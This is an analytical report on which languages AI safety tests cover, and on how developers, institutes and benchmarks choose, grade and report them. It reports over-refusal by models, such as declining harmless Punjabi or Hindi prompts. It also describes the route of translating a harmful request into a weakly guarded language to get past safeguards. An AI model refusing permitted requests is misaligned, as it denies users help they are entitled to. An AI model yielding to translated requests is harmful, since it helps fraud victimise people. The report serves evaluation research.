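# How the choice of test languages in AI safety evaluation decides who is protected

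## How safety testing works and where language enters it

Safety evaluation means checking, usually before release, how an AI model responds to requests for help with something harmful, and whether it still helps when a request only sounds harmful. The models at issue are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from text in many languages and can answer questions in dozens of them, but safety tests usually cover fewer languages. A developer picks some languages, writes prompts in them or translates prompts into them, and publishes the results. People can only infer how the model behaves in the other languages. Language coverage means which languages a safety test includes and how thoroughly it tests each one.

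### From prompts to rates

The basic tool of safety testing is a safety suite, a collection of test prompts with rules for grading the answers. Developers report a model's tests at release in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example. Anthropic sent the model single prompts from 16 policy areas, including illegal drugs and targeted violence, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The prompts included plainly harmful requests as well as requests on the same subjects that deserved an answer.

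The test produces two numbers. The harmful response rate is the share of harmful requests that draw an answer judged harmful, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests the model declines because they look dangerous. Developers need both because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's first message, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful prompts, so its harmful response rate was about 5.3%. Its over-refusal rate was 0%. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's own chat site, the harmful response rate fell to about 0.5% and over-refusal rose to 0.34%. OpenAI also reported on both measures in September 2026, saying that its GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones.

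Safety tests usually produce too many answers for people to read, so much of the grading is done by an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of how harms carry across languages, uses a simple version in which the judge decides whether the assistant refused and, separately, whether it produced something harmful. These are separate yes/no questions because a model can fail to refuse and still write nothing dangerous, perhaps because it misunderstood, or it can open with a refusal and then give the instructions anyway. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) uses three models, two to label each answer and a third to decide where they differ.

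Government AI safety institutes jointly ran a fuller version of the workflow, which Vij, Chua and colleagues describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). People and machines translated English prompts into nine more languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Two models answered the prompts, and a third judged the answers. Annotators at the institutes then marked whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and their verdict stood when they disagreed with the judge. The judge did well enough to serve as a baseline, but the institutes concluded that human oversight is still necessary, especially for subtle harms. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, for instance, models sometimes gave a warning followed by partial harmful instructions, which a hasty grader could mistake for a safe answer.

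### What a developer does about a failure

When a test reveals a problem, the developer has two main remedies. One is to train the model further on examples of harmful requests with good refusals, and of harmless requests with helpful answers, until its behaviour shifts. The other is to add a guardrail classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch announcement from June, describes a variant in which queries on some sensitive topics go to a different, less capable model. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

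A guard therefore has its own error rates, separate from those of the model underneath. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a study of guardrail classifiers for Bengali, reports the share of unsafe prompts that a guard catches and the share of safe prompts that it wrongly flags. Anthropic ran the Fable 5.1 tests above without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the 5.3% describes the model alone and may differ from the rate customers encounter.

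Developers can also patch a failure more easily by rewriting the system prompt. Tests showed that Anthropic's June models had become worse at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the instructions on its chat site. The case is a small example of the whole sequence working, from testing for a failure to recognising and fixing it.

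In this report, a speaker is protected if someone would test for failures in their language, recognise them and fix them. A model may behave well in a language that nobody has tested. Speakers of that language are then safe but not protected, because nobody would notice if the next version behaved worse.

### One request in two languages

Suppose two users ask a chatbot for a phone script that would trick a stranger into revealing a mobile-money PIN. One asks in English. The other, writing from Bangladesh, asks in Bengali and names bKash, one of the country's dominant mobile-money services.

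Any broad test suite will contain something close to the English request, because it is a familiar type. The suite may have no counterpart to the Bengali request, most simply because it doesn't include Bengali. Anthropic's harmful-request tests, for example, cover seven languages, and Bengali is not one of them. The same system card does cover Bengali in an exam-style benchmark of ten Indian languages and English, on which the model averaged 93.0%. So Anthropic has good evidence that the model can help people who write in Bengali, but the card's standard test of whether it helps them do harm leaves out their language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) found that such uneven reporting was common. Of 24 leading models with a published report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 had reports describing safety training and adversarial testing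 in several.

Adding Bengali to the test languages helps less than one might expect if the prompts are translations. A translator working from an English fraud prompt would produce a Bengali sentence about a bank account. A native-authored prompt, which a speaker writes in the language itself, is likelier to mention bKash. It may also mix in English words, as young Bangladeshis do when they text. Mixing languages within a message or sentence is called code-switching. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) searched twelve open English safety datasets, with 80,587 prompts in total, for 20 terms tied to harms in Bangladesh. The only match was the word "dowry", with no Bangladeshi context. "Methamphetamine" appeared 290 times, but *yaba*, the local name for pills that contain it, never appeared. English datasets can be expected to lack Bengali vocabulary, and the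 paper acknowledges that the broad categories of harm are well represented and that its search does not prove the missing words cause unsafe answers. The difference in country names is harder to dismiss, since Bangladesh appeared twice and India 85 times.

Even when a test includes Bengali, an average across languages can hide a poor result in it. Yong and colleagues reworked published scores for a set of early chatbots, now of historical interest only. One of them, Vicuna, averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness over ten languages, but scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. They suggest reporting the average alongside a worst-language score, which is the model's lowest safety score in any tested language. Anthropic's headline rates also pool results from seven languages, so a weak result in one of them would not be visible.

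Even if the test includes a good Bengali prompt and the model writes the script, a grader still has to recognise the answer as harmful. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had native speakers check their LLM judge in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but relied on Google Translate for the other foreign languages. Even native speakers find some answers hard to judge. Two annotators working for Islam and colleagues agreed only moderately on which answers were unsafe, with a kappa of 0.586 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

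Guardrail classifiers varied far more. On the same benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard agreed with the researchers' LLM judge at a kappa of 0.667, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 0.014, about the level expected by chance. Islam and colleagues attribute the low score to mismatched thresholds, since Llama Guard flagged about 15% of cases, roughly the share their judge called fully harmful. That explanation seems incomplete, because a classifier that flagged only the worst 15% would still agree with the judge well above chance, with a kappa near 0.27 on the paper's overall rates. Llama Guard must also have been flagging different cases from the judge. It is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to Bengali, because the figure also covers the benchmark's English prompts.

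The threshold for calling an answer a failure also affects how languages compare. Fully harmful answers were rarer in the benchmark's three Bengali versions (8 to 14% of answers) than in its two English ones (19 to 21%). Including partly harmful answers raises the rates to 46 to 63% in Bengali and 50 to 53% in English, so neither language is consistently worse on that measure.

The last step is repair, in which the developer trains the model on new examples. If the developer saw the failure only in English, those examples will probably be in English too, and Bengali speakers will benefit only as far as the trained behaviour carries over to Bengali, which is called cross-lingual transfer. Researchers have also tried training in many languages directly. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses templates for a long list of languages that includes Bengali, whereas the refusal training in *Multilingual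 Refusal Alignment* centres on twelve European languages. In either case, someone has to rerun the Bengali test to know whether the fix worked, and include harmless prompts. Otherwise, a repair could make the model refuse a Bangladeshi journalist investigating mobile-money fraud, and nobody would find out. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark has no harmless prompts for comparison.

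### Many speakers, little data

Researchers usually class Bengali as a low-resource language, even though it has about 230 million native speakers, because it has little digital text and annotated data for its number of speakers. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, argue that the term conflates three kinds of shortage: of training data, of benchmarks made for the language, and of institutions with the staff and money to build them.

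Bengali is short of data, but several research groups have written safety benchmarks for it, and Mustafa and Wu count it among the languages with the most native-authored test material. Central Asian languages, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and those of much of sub-Saharan Africa have almost nothing comparable. Bengali is, if anything, among the better-served low-resource languages. The remaining problem for its speakers is that these benchmarks protect them only if developers run the tests and act on the results.

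Because the amount of data in a language does not reliably reflect how many people speak it, the number of languages in a test is a poor guide to how many people the test covers. A better measure is user-weighted coverage, the share of a system's users whose language the test includes. Two test suites with ten languages each could have very different user-weighted coverage.

### Who is at risk

Weak testing in a language exposes two groups of people, and their interests do not always line up.

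The first group is the speakers themselves. They may get unsafe answers, such as bad advice in a crisis, or be refused help that an English speaker would get. These refusals get less attention but can be common. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, the small open model Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, and models from the Qwen and Llama families refused roughly 22 to 33% in most of the languages. Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused least, so the refusal rate depends on the model as well as the language.

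The second group can live anywhere and need not know the language. If a model's safeguards are weaker in Bengali, a fraudster in Toronto can use a translation program to turn an English request into Bengali, submit it, and translate the answer back. The victims might all be English speakers. This is why Zhang and colleagues describe weak safeguards in languages such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese as a potential global safety concern.

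For the first group, the number of speakers matters a great deal, so user-weighted coverage is the natural measure. For the second, it hardly matters, because a language with fifty thousand speakers works as well as one with 230 million if the model understands it. The worst-language score is more informative for this group. The remedies can also conflict. A developer worried only about misuse could have the model refuse anything doubtful in Bengali, which would protect strangers but make the model less useful to ordinary Bengali speakers.

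### The claim and its rival

The choice of test languages may largely determine who is protected. Developers fix the failures they find in the languages they test, so people who speak other languages are left with weaker safeguards, and no one is positioned to notice. Results such as those in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) make this plausible. Averaged over several model families, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones.

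The rival claim is that safety learned in English mostly carries over to other languages. If so, the choice of test languages has modest consequences, because a model that behaves well in a handful of languages will behave tolerably in the others, and the effort of testing a thirtieth language might do more good elsewhere. Some evidence supports this claim. In the safety institutes' exercise, results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 22 of 61 model configurations were most vulnerable in English.

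Both sides can accept that models behave differently in different languages. They disagree about how well results in the tested languages predict behaviour in the others, and about whether a fix made in English also works for someone who writes in Bengali.

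## How benchmark languages get chosen

How researchers pick test languages partly determines whether the results predict a model's behaviour in other languages. If they drew ten at random from all the languages a model can write, the average result would be a fair guide to the rest. But languages chosen because they are easy to translate into and easy to grade tend to have plenty of digital text, and models probably behave best in those. The results would then overstate how well models behave for speakers of other languages.

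The best evidence of how researchers choose benchmark languages is the reasons they give, usually in a sentence or two. Researchers choosing by need would mention how many people speak a language or why models might be weak in it, while those choosing by convenience would mention translators, colleagues and software.

### English prompts and machine translation

Mustafa and Wu found in their review that most multilingual safety tests begin as English ones. The safety institutes' joint exercise took all 699 of its prompts from three existing English datasets. The largest share, 400 prompts, came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. Vij and colleagues sensibly wanted reputable, current datasets, and using the same prompts everywhere makes languages easier to compare. But testers can then include a language only if a person or a machine can translate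 the prompts into it. Where a translation was incomplete, the language could be left out of the headline figures.

Machine translation makes it very easy to add languages to a benchmark. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English collection, and translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog with Meta's NLLB-200 model. A small version of Llama Guard then labelled the answers. None of this requires a Yoruba speaker. Convenience therefore doesn't always favour the biggest languages. NLLB-200 covers about 200 languages, and a team that relies on it can add Yoruba as easily as French.

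Translation quality can affect which languages a benchmark includes. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets one language at a time. One project had put Hausa and Swahili, each spoken by tens of millions of people, through the same translation and checking steps. The Swahili text comfortably passed the project's own quality threshold, but the Hausa policy material fell short. A team that enforced the threshold would have to drop Hausa or pay for better translation, while a team that kept the Hausa text as it was would overstate its coverage.

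Researchers who want to cover more languages may also choose their translation tool for that reason. For *XTRUST* (2024), a test of trustworthiness in ten languages, researchers compared Google, Bing and GPT translations of 50 items and chose Google Translate, partly because it supported more languages.

### Who can read the answers

Vij and colleagues say they chose the ten languages in the joint exercise to cover both higher- and lower-resourced languages, and because the institutes had native speakers of them. The availability of speakers seems to have shaped much of the list. Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu are not official languages of any participating country, so they were probably included because individual researchers spoke them. The list leaves out Spanish, Hindi and Arabic, which have far more speakers than most of the languages on it. The selection reflects whom the institutes happened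 to hire more than a bias towards well-resourced languages, since it favoured Telugu.

A decision made for good ethical reasons can have the same effect. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) tested models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The researchers chose not to hire outside annotators, to spare them the unsafe material. Co-authors and close colleagues checked samples of 100 prompts instead, which limits human checking to languages they happen to read.

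The clearest evidence that languages are chosen for convenience comes from studies that use automatic graders. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used prompts from RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts that people had adapted or written in 28 languages. It tested only 17 of them because Perspective API, Google's automatic toxicity scorer, couldn't score answers in the other eleven, even though usable prompts existed. XTRUST's ten languages are also all ones that Perspective can score. The XTRUST paper also cites model support and a spread of regions, though none of the ten languages is native to Southeast Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

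Both studies date from 2024, and this limit has since eased. An LLM judge will return a verdict in almost any language, so a team no longer has to drop a language because it has no grader, though the grades may be worse. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) compared ten models' toxicity labels with those of human annotators and found that agreement was up to about 10% lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The gap may be smaller with newer models.

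Translating the text into English before grading it may help, but *Translate, Then Detect* (2025) found that the benefit strongly correlated with both the language's resources and the quality of the translation. Translation therefore helps least with low-resource languages, where graders most need the help.

Speakers of a language and automated graders can partly substitute for each other. Singapore's institute, which ran the joint exercise, chose its LLM judge by weighing cost against performance after some small checks. It could accept an imperfect judge because staff at the institutes would read the answers anyway. The languages most likely to go untested are those with neither a reliable grader nor a speaker on the team.

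### What another language costs

Hiring people to adapt prompts costs more than machine translation, though perhaps less than expected. For RTP-LX, one professional translator per language reworked about 1,000 English prompts, originally from Reddit. The translators replaced American references with local equivalents where they could, a practice known as transcreation. They earned between 19 and 54 US dollars an hour, depending on location and seniority. Three annotators per language then scored the material for 10 to 46.50 dollars an hour. Human graders in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023) earned similar amounts, with starting rates of 14 to 30 dollars an hour.

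If a translator gets through 20 prompts an hour, which is only a guess, a thousand prompts would take 50 hours and cost between 950 and 2,700 dollars per language. Annotation would add a good deal, because three people had to score every prompt and its completions on eight scales. Even so, the wages for one language would probably come to thousands or low tens of thousands of dollars. That could stop a university group from adding a language, but it can't be what stops a large AI developer.

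Checking translations is cheaper still. For *PolyGuard* (2025), a guardrail classifier covering 17 languages, researchers paid people on the crowdwork site Prolific 12 dollars an hour to check 50 items in each of 16 languages, with three people per item. If each of these 2,400 judgements took three minutes, the wages would have come to about 1,440 dollars.

These prices apply only if workers have signed up. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) could not find annotators for the 15 African languages in *AfriHate* on Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They recruited and trained native speakers themselves, with a lead for each language to control quality.

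Annotators were one difficulty in building AfriHate, a collection of social-media posts labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. Collecting the posts was another. Twitter's data service supported only two of the languages, Amharic and Tigrinya. Existing software for identifying languages was unreliable on African posts, so the team trained its own. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers gathered every post by hand. AfriHate has authors from more than 20 institutions. Its funding came from the Lacuna Fund, an initiative of the Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charitable arm and a Canadian government research agency.

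A safety suite in those languages would probably require less work than AfriHate did, because a team writing prompts for chatbots could skip collecting tweets. The team would still need annotators. If a language has an established annotation market, the cost is an hourly wage, but for other languages someone has to assemble a workforce first, and no single test is likely to justify that expense.

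This gives funders a lot of influence over which languages get good tests. AfriHate depended on a grant aimed at this kind of gap. RTP-LX had a company behind it, since de Wynter and colleagues almost all worked at Microsoft. Large developers could support a test in any language, so their omissions look more like a matter of priorities than of cost. Commercial support for a language also seems to matter. Yong and colleagues observed that developers mostly do adversarial testing in the languages on which they have fine-tuned their models.

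### What researchers publish

Yong and colleagues also made the main count of which languages safety researchers study. They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading professional body for language technology, for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They went through nearly 300 and recorded each paper's topic, the languages it covered and whether it named them. About 28% were not about the safety of language models, so the findings are based on a little over 200 papers. In repeated checks on sets of 20 papers, pairs of annotators agreed well on the topic, whether a paper covered any language besides English, and whether it named its languages, with average kappas between 0.80 and 0.83.

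English-only papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Part of the increase reflects the field's growth, which would widen the gap even if the proportions stayed the same, but Yong and colleagues say that the growth went disproportionately to English-only work. Researchers studied Chinese, the second most studied language, about a tenth as often as English. English led in every topic, by the widest margin in alignment and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

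In the survey, 50.6% of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while every paper that covered another language named it. This may be the survey's strongest sign that English is used for convenience, since it suggests that in about half of the English-only work nobody thought of the language as a choice.

Publishing may reinforce the pattern, although the evidence is weaker. Papers on a single language other than English were 46% more likely than English-only papers to appear at a workshop instead of a main conference. Yong and colleagues interpret this as a higher barrier to prestigious venues. Such papers may also have been narrower, or certain workshops may have sought them out. A survey of published papers can't distinguish between these explanations because it excludes rejected papers.

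The survey also found that researchers usually study other languages many at a time. Afrikaans appeared in just one paper, alongside about 30 other languages. Yong and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer papers on many languages to papers on one. If so, researchers have an incentive to add languages with as little effort as possible, which favors machine translation. Onuoha and colleagues describe how a dataset advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain, for one low-resource language, a few hundred machine-translated prompts that a single person checked.

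Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues for their survey because they thought them more linguistically diverse than the big machine-learning conferences, so the wider field may lean even more towards English. But their keyword filter probably makes the field look more focused on English than it is, because much safety-related work in other languages concerns hate speech or offensive language and may never use the word "safety". AfriHate's abstract doesn't use it, so the filter would have missed the paper even if it had appeared in time. The data also stop at 2024, a long time ago in this field, and Yong and colleagues hoped that a count a year later would look better.

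Nobody appears to have repeated the count since. The closest work is a review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), which selected 50 studies from about 1,500 records in three academic databases. Most of those studies date from 2025 or 2026, so research on the subject has grown. But the review excluded English-only work, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed. It discusses only three benchmarks for African languages. AfriHate isn't among them, even though its two lead authors also worked on the review, which suggests that any such count depends heavily on what one calls safety.

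### Choosing languages by stated criteria

The reasons given for choosing languages in the joint exercise, XTRUST and the toxicity study include available speakers, software and model support. None of the three gives the number of people at risk as a reason for including a language. Two of the teams also wanted variety, so it seems that convenience limits which languages researchers consider and they then aim for a reasonable spread among those.

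In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) set out criteria for deciding which of Africa's more than 2,000 languages should come first in future safety benchmarks, before naming any. They belong to Masakhane, a research community for African languages, and an MLCommons grant supported their work.

Their report uses four main criteria:

- **Text:** how much of the language appears in Wikipedia and in large web collections used to train models. African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in one of these, FineWeb2.
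- **Model performance:** how well current models do on standard tests in the language. Translation into the language counts most, because it requires a model to write as well as to understand.
- **National policy:** whether any country where people speak the language has a national AI policy, as a sign of likely oversight and investment. Only 12 of 54 African countries had one.
- **Speakers:** how many people speak the language, as a rough measure of its importance to society.

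Before applying these, Azime and colleagues excluded languages that did not appear in FLORES-200, a translation benchmark covering about 200 languages, because they had no other standard way to compare them with the rest. They made one exception, for Nigerian Pidgin, because it has so many speakers. That left 58 entries, with a few languages listed twice because they appear in two scripts. They rated 15 as fully ready, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu and Somali. Another 10 were mostly ready, including Xhosa, Twi and Tunisian Arabic, and 33 were "emerging", including Wolof, Tigrinya, Lingala and Moroccan Arabic. All other African languages went into a fourth category, "foundational support needed".

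Choosing languages this way could repeat the bias in a more orderly form. The amount of text in a language and a model's performance in it are not really separate criteria. Across 14 African languages, Azime and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.85 between the amount of text and GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying topics, and 0.64 for translation (1 would mean identical rankings), though they advise caution with so few languages. A language with little text is therefore disadvantaged on both criteria. Requiring languages to be in FLORES-200 has a similar effect, since it excludes languages that lack a benchmark from a list meant to decide which languages get the next one. FLORES-200 also has known faults, to which Azime and colleagues partly attribute Yoruba's low translation scores.

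Their use of translation scores is particularly awkward. Poor machine translation makes testing in a language difficult, and their ranking counts a poor score against including the language in a safety benchmark. But they also point out that poor translation leaves a language exposed to safety problems that nobody would discover by testing in high-resource languages, which is a reason to include it.

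When money is limited, it makes some sense to start with languages in which a safety test will produce a clear result. If a model can barely write a language, a test in it may measure very little, because a garbled answer is neither a refusal nor useful to a criminal. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* kept only the types of request that its model could attempt in all six languages, because the rest measured capability instead of safety.

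But this assumes that a model which writes a language badly also understands it badly. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o, prompted in languages such as Fon, Tigrinya and Bambara, often failed to reply in the same language and frequently defaulted to English. In some of those cases, the model may have understood the request well enough to answer it. An answer in English would not stop someone who reads English and wants to get past the safeguards. And a garbled answer can harm a speaker who needs medical advice.

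The performance figures will also become outdated quickly. They come from models such as Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which newer models have overtaken, so some of the "emerging" languages may already be ready by the report's standard.

Performance did not decide every rating, though. GPT-4o also struggled to reply in Sotho, Swati and Oromo, yet the report rates Southern and Northern Sotho as fully ready, and Swati and West Central Oromo as mostly ready. Moroccan Arabic ended up in the third category, although it has many millions of speakers and more text in FineWeb2 than any other African language. Azime and colleagues don't explain why, and they give no formula for combining the criteria. One possible reason is that Morocco was still drafting its AI policy. If so, that criterion seems misplaced, since people whose government has no AI policy arguably need outside testing more.

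So the readiness list partly repeats the bias, mainly in the order in which languages would be added. Using it would still be a large expansion, because the joint exercise included only one language native to sub-Saharan Africa, Kiswahili. The list is also easier to dispute than a selection limited to languages the team happened to speak, because someone who thinks Moroccan Arabic belongs higher can argue about each of the four criteria.

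## Which languages the main safety suites test

Anyone can run a public safety suite, but developers are not required to fix the problems it reveals. Developers run their own tests before release, and a bad result in those tests can lead to more training or a new safeguard. If a language appears in a dozen academic benchmarks but in no developer's tests, its speakers may still be poorly protected, even though researchers may know a lot about how models behave in that language.

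### Public suites

Three well-known suites, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildGuard, contain only English prompts. All three date from 2024, and researchers still build on them. One team translated HarmBench requests, and much of PolyGuard's data is machine-translated from WildGuard. So a few teams' choices about English prompts still shape what a test in Yoruba or Thai covers.

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, the Frontier Model Forum estimates in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the older suites, XSafety and MultiJail, appeared in 2023 with ten languages each, including English. MultiJail's languages were selected more deliberately than most,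 based on how much web text exists in each. Besides English, it has three languages with a lot of text, three with a moderate amount and three with little, including Javanese.

| Public suite or exercise | Year | Languages | Where the prompts come from | Results by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, StrongREJECT, WildGuard | 2024 | English | English originals | One language only |
| XSafety | 2023 | 10 | Translation | Yes |
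| MultiJail | 2023 | 10 | Human translation from English | Yes |
| XTRUST | 2024 | 10 | Machine translation | Yes |
| RTP-LX | 2024 | 28 | English prompts that translators adapted, plus some local ones | Yes |
| PolyGuard | 2025 | 17 | Mostly machine translation | Yes |
| AfriHate | 2025 | 15 | Real social-media posts | Yes |
| Safety institutes' joint exercise | 2026 | 10 | Translation from English | Yes |
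| AILuminate, text version | 2026 | English, French, some Chinese | Varies by language | One benchmark per language |

The numbers in the table make the field's coverage look slightly better than it is. RTP-LX has the most languages, but it deals with toxic text, and AfriHate deals with hateful posts. Neither tests whether a chatbot will help someone commit fraud in Hausa. The Frontier Model Forum similarly complains that current multilingual work tends to concentrate on harms such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety.

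The lists also overlap. AILuminate is backed by an industry consortium, the joint exercise by several governments, and Anthropic's harmful-request tests by a leading developer, so these three are probably the most likely to influence what developers do. Their text tests together include 13 languages: Arabic, Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Russian and Telugu. None of them includes Spanish, Portuguese, German, Bengali or Indonesian. Spanish and German are not low-resource languages, so the gaps extend beyond the languages people usually worry about.

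Leaving out Spanish may do little harm if models behave in Spanish much as they do in French. Developers could also test Spanish with XSafety. Still, it is odd that government-run tests cover Telugu but not Spanish.

Regional suites fill some of the gaps. South Asia has IndicSafe and the Bengali benchmark that Islam and colleagues built. In Southeast Asia and neighbouring countries, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, organised a red-teaming challenge, in which people try to provoke bad answers from models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 350 participants in nine Asian countries elicited over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. The challenge tested only for bias, so it would not have detected other failures, such as a model writing a phishing message in Thai.

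Anthropic and XSafety both include Arabic, but Anthropic's list has a single entry for it, whereas Azime and colleagues rated Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic separately and put them in different readiness groups. A test that uses only formal written Arabic may reveal little about how a model responds to someone typing in Moroccan dialect. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by dialect and script where they matter, which would at least show which kind of Arabic a developer had tested.

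### AILuminate

AILuminate is unusually influential for a public suite. The safety institutes took more than half of their prompts from it, and people from Google and Microsoft lead the work on extending it. It sorts harms into 12 categories. The suite began in English, and MLCommons added French in February 2025 and promised to add Chinese and Hindi that year.

Of the promised languages, Chinese is only partly covered and Hindi has no text test. MLCommons' project page, *Expanding AILuminate*, lists English, French and "limited Chinese" for text. It lists Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese among the languages the consortium is exploring for a different kind of test, in which each prompt combines words with an image. In July 2026, 17 months after the promise, the Frontier Model Forum still described AILuminate as covering Chinese, French and English, with the other five languages planned.

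The delay may partly reflect higher standards. MLCommons is developing more than 7,000 text-and-image prompts across its target languages, designed to be locally relevant, and having native speakers validate them. It is also adapting the 12 hazard categories for each region, since views on what counts as harmful vary. This should produce better tests than machine-translating AILuminate's English prompts into Hindi, which a team could do in an afternoon. But in the meantime, a developer who relies on AILuminate has no Hindi text results, and a rough translation might have caught the worst failures.

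The list of languages also matches the list of partners fairly closely. The partners include Seoul National University, Yonsei University and South Korea's AI safety institute; Japan's National Institute of Informatics; IIT Madras, which is in a Tamil-speaking state; and IMDA in Singapore, where Malay and Tamil are official languages. None of the named partners is African or Latin American, and none of the named languages is native to either region. MLCommons says that "others" are also under study, so the list of languages may grow. It is hard to tell whether the consortium chose the languages or the partners first, but either way a language seems to need an institution to advocate for including it.

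### What developers report

Anthropic tested the same seven languages for two models in 2026 but reported the results differently. In February, it published a separate figure for each language for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model responded harmlessly to 99.38% of harmful prompts overall and to 99.10% in Russian, its worst language. Someone testing the chatbot in Russian would probably not notice a difference that small.

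Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.41% of harmless prompts overall, but 0.94% in Hindi and 0.21% in English. These over-refusal rates are low, but the Hindi rate is more than four times the English rate. The same card shows that Arabic and Hindi also had the two highest over-refusal rates for the larger models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The pattern is probably not noise, since it appears in all three models.

The tables also offer some support for the view that the worry about other languages is overdone. Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to 0.90% of the English prompts, its highest rate in the seven languages, and to only 0.13% of the Arabic ones.

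In September, Anthropic published only pooled rates for Fable 5.1, which could conceal a much higher rate in one language. Sonnet 4.6's overall rates match the plain average of its seven languages, so each language appears to count equally, however many people use it. Fable 5.1's harmful response rate without a system prompt was about 5.3%. If that rate was averaged the same way, and six of its seven languages had matched the 3.1% of the previous model, Fable 5, the seventh would have been at about 19%.

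Nothing in the card suggests that this happened. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, the previous release, and traced most of the difference to prompts about illegal drugs, where the model often refused the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. Anthropic found this by breaking the results down by subject, and it presumably has them by language as well. Its staff may therefore be able to spot a language in which the model does poorly, but Hindi speakers and outside researchers can no longer do so from the published figures.

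In July, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended reporting results by language and type of harm, and warned against combining them into one overall score. Its advice was about tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but the reasoning applies just as well to ordinary harmful requests.

Anthropic finds far more problems in its multi-turn tests than with single prompts. In the multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays a user who pursues a goal over a whole conversation, following a persona and tactics that Anthropic's policy experts wrote. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.30% of risky single prompts but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the conversations. With the chat site's system prompt, the conversation figure rose to 94%. On child safety, the figures without a system prompt were 99.90% for single prompts and 84% for conversations.

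The card's description of the multi-turn method doesn't name any language. Its tables for suicide and child safety specify that the single-prompt results include "all tested languages" but don't specify this for the multi-turn conversations. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the conversations were in English. One of the newer tests includes scenarios about adapting state propaganda for new audiences, which would often require switching languages.

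Testing in more languages would not have helped much at this scale. The 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 points, about what 50 independent conversations would give. Splitting 50 conversations among seven languages would leave about seven in each, too few to tell whether a low score reflected poor performance in that language or chance. To report results by language, Anthropic would have to run several times as many conversations. Since a model plays the user, most of the extra work would probably be checking that the simulated Korean user sounds like someone in distress in Korea and that the grader can follow the conversation.

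OpenAI discloses even less about its test languages. The main safety test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of difficult conversations modelled on real use and built around cases that earlier models handled badly. The card does not name a language in its description of this test, or in its descriptions of the tests for teenage users, for agents that act on a user's behalf and for jailbreaks.

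OpenAI's approach could still cover languages that Anthropic's misses. People write to ChatGPT in many languages, so a test that draws on their conversations might include Spanish or Bengali even if nobody decided to add them. But OpenAI deliberately picked cases where its models had gone wrong, which a person or an automated system first had to notice. If its graders are worse at recognising harmful answers in Bengali, fewer Bengali failures will get into the test. Without a breakdown by language, there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

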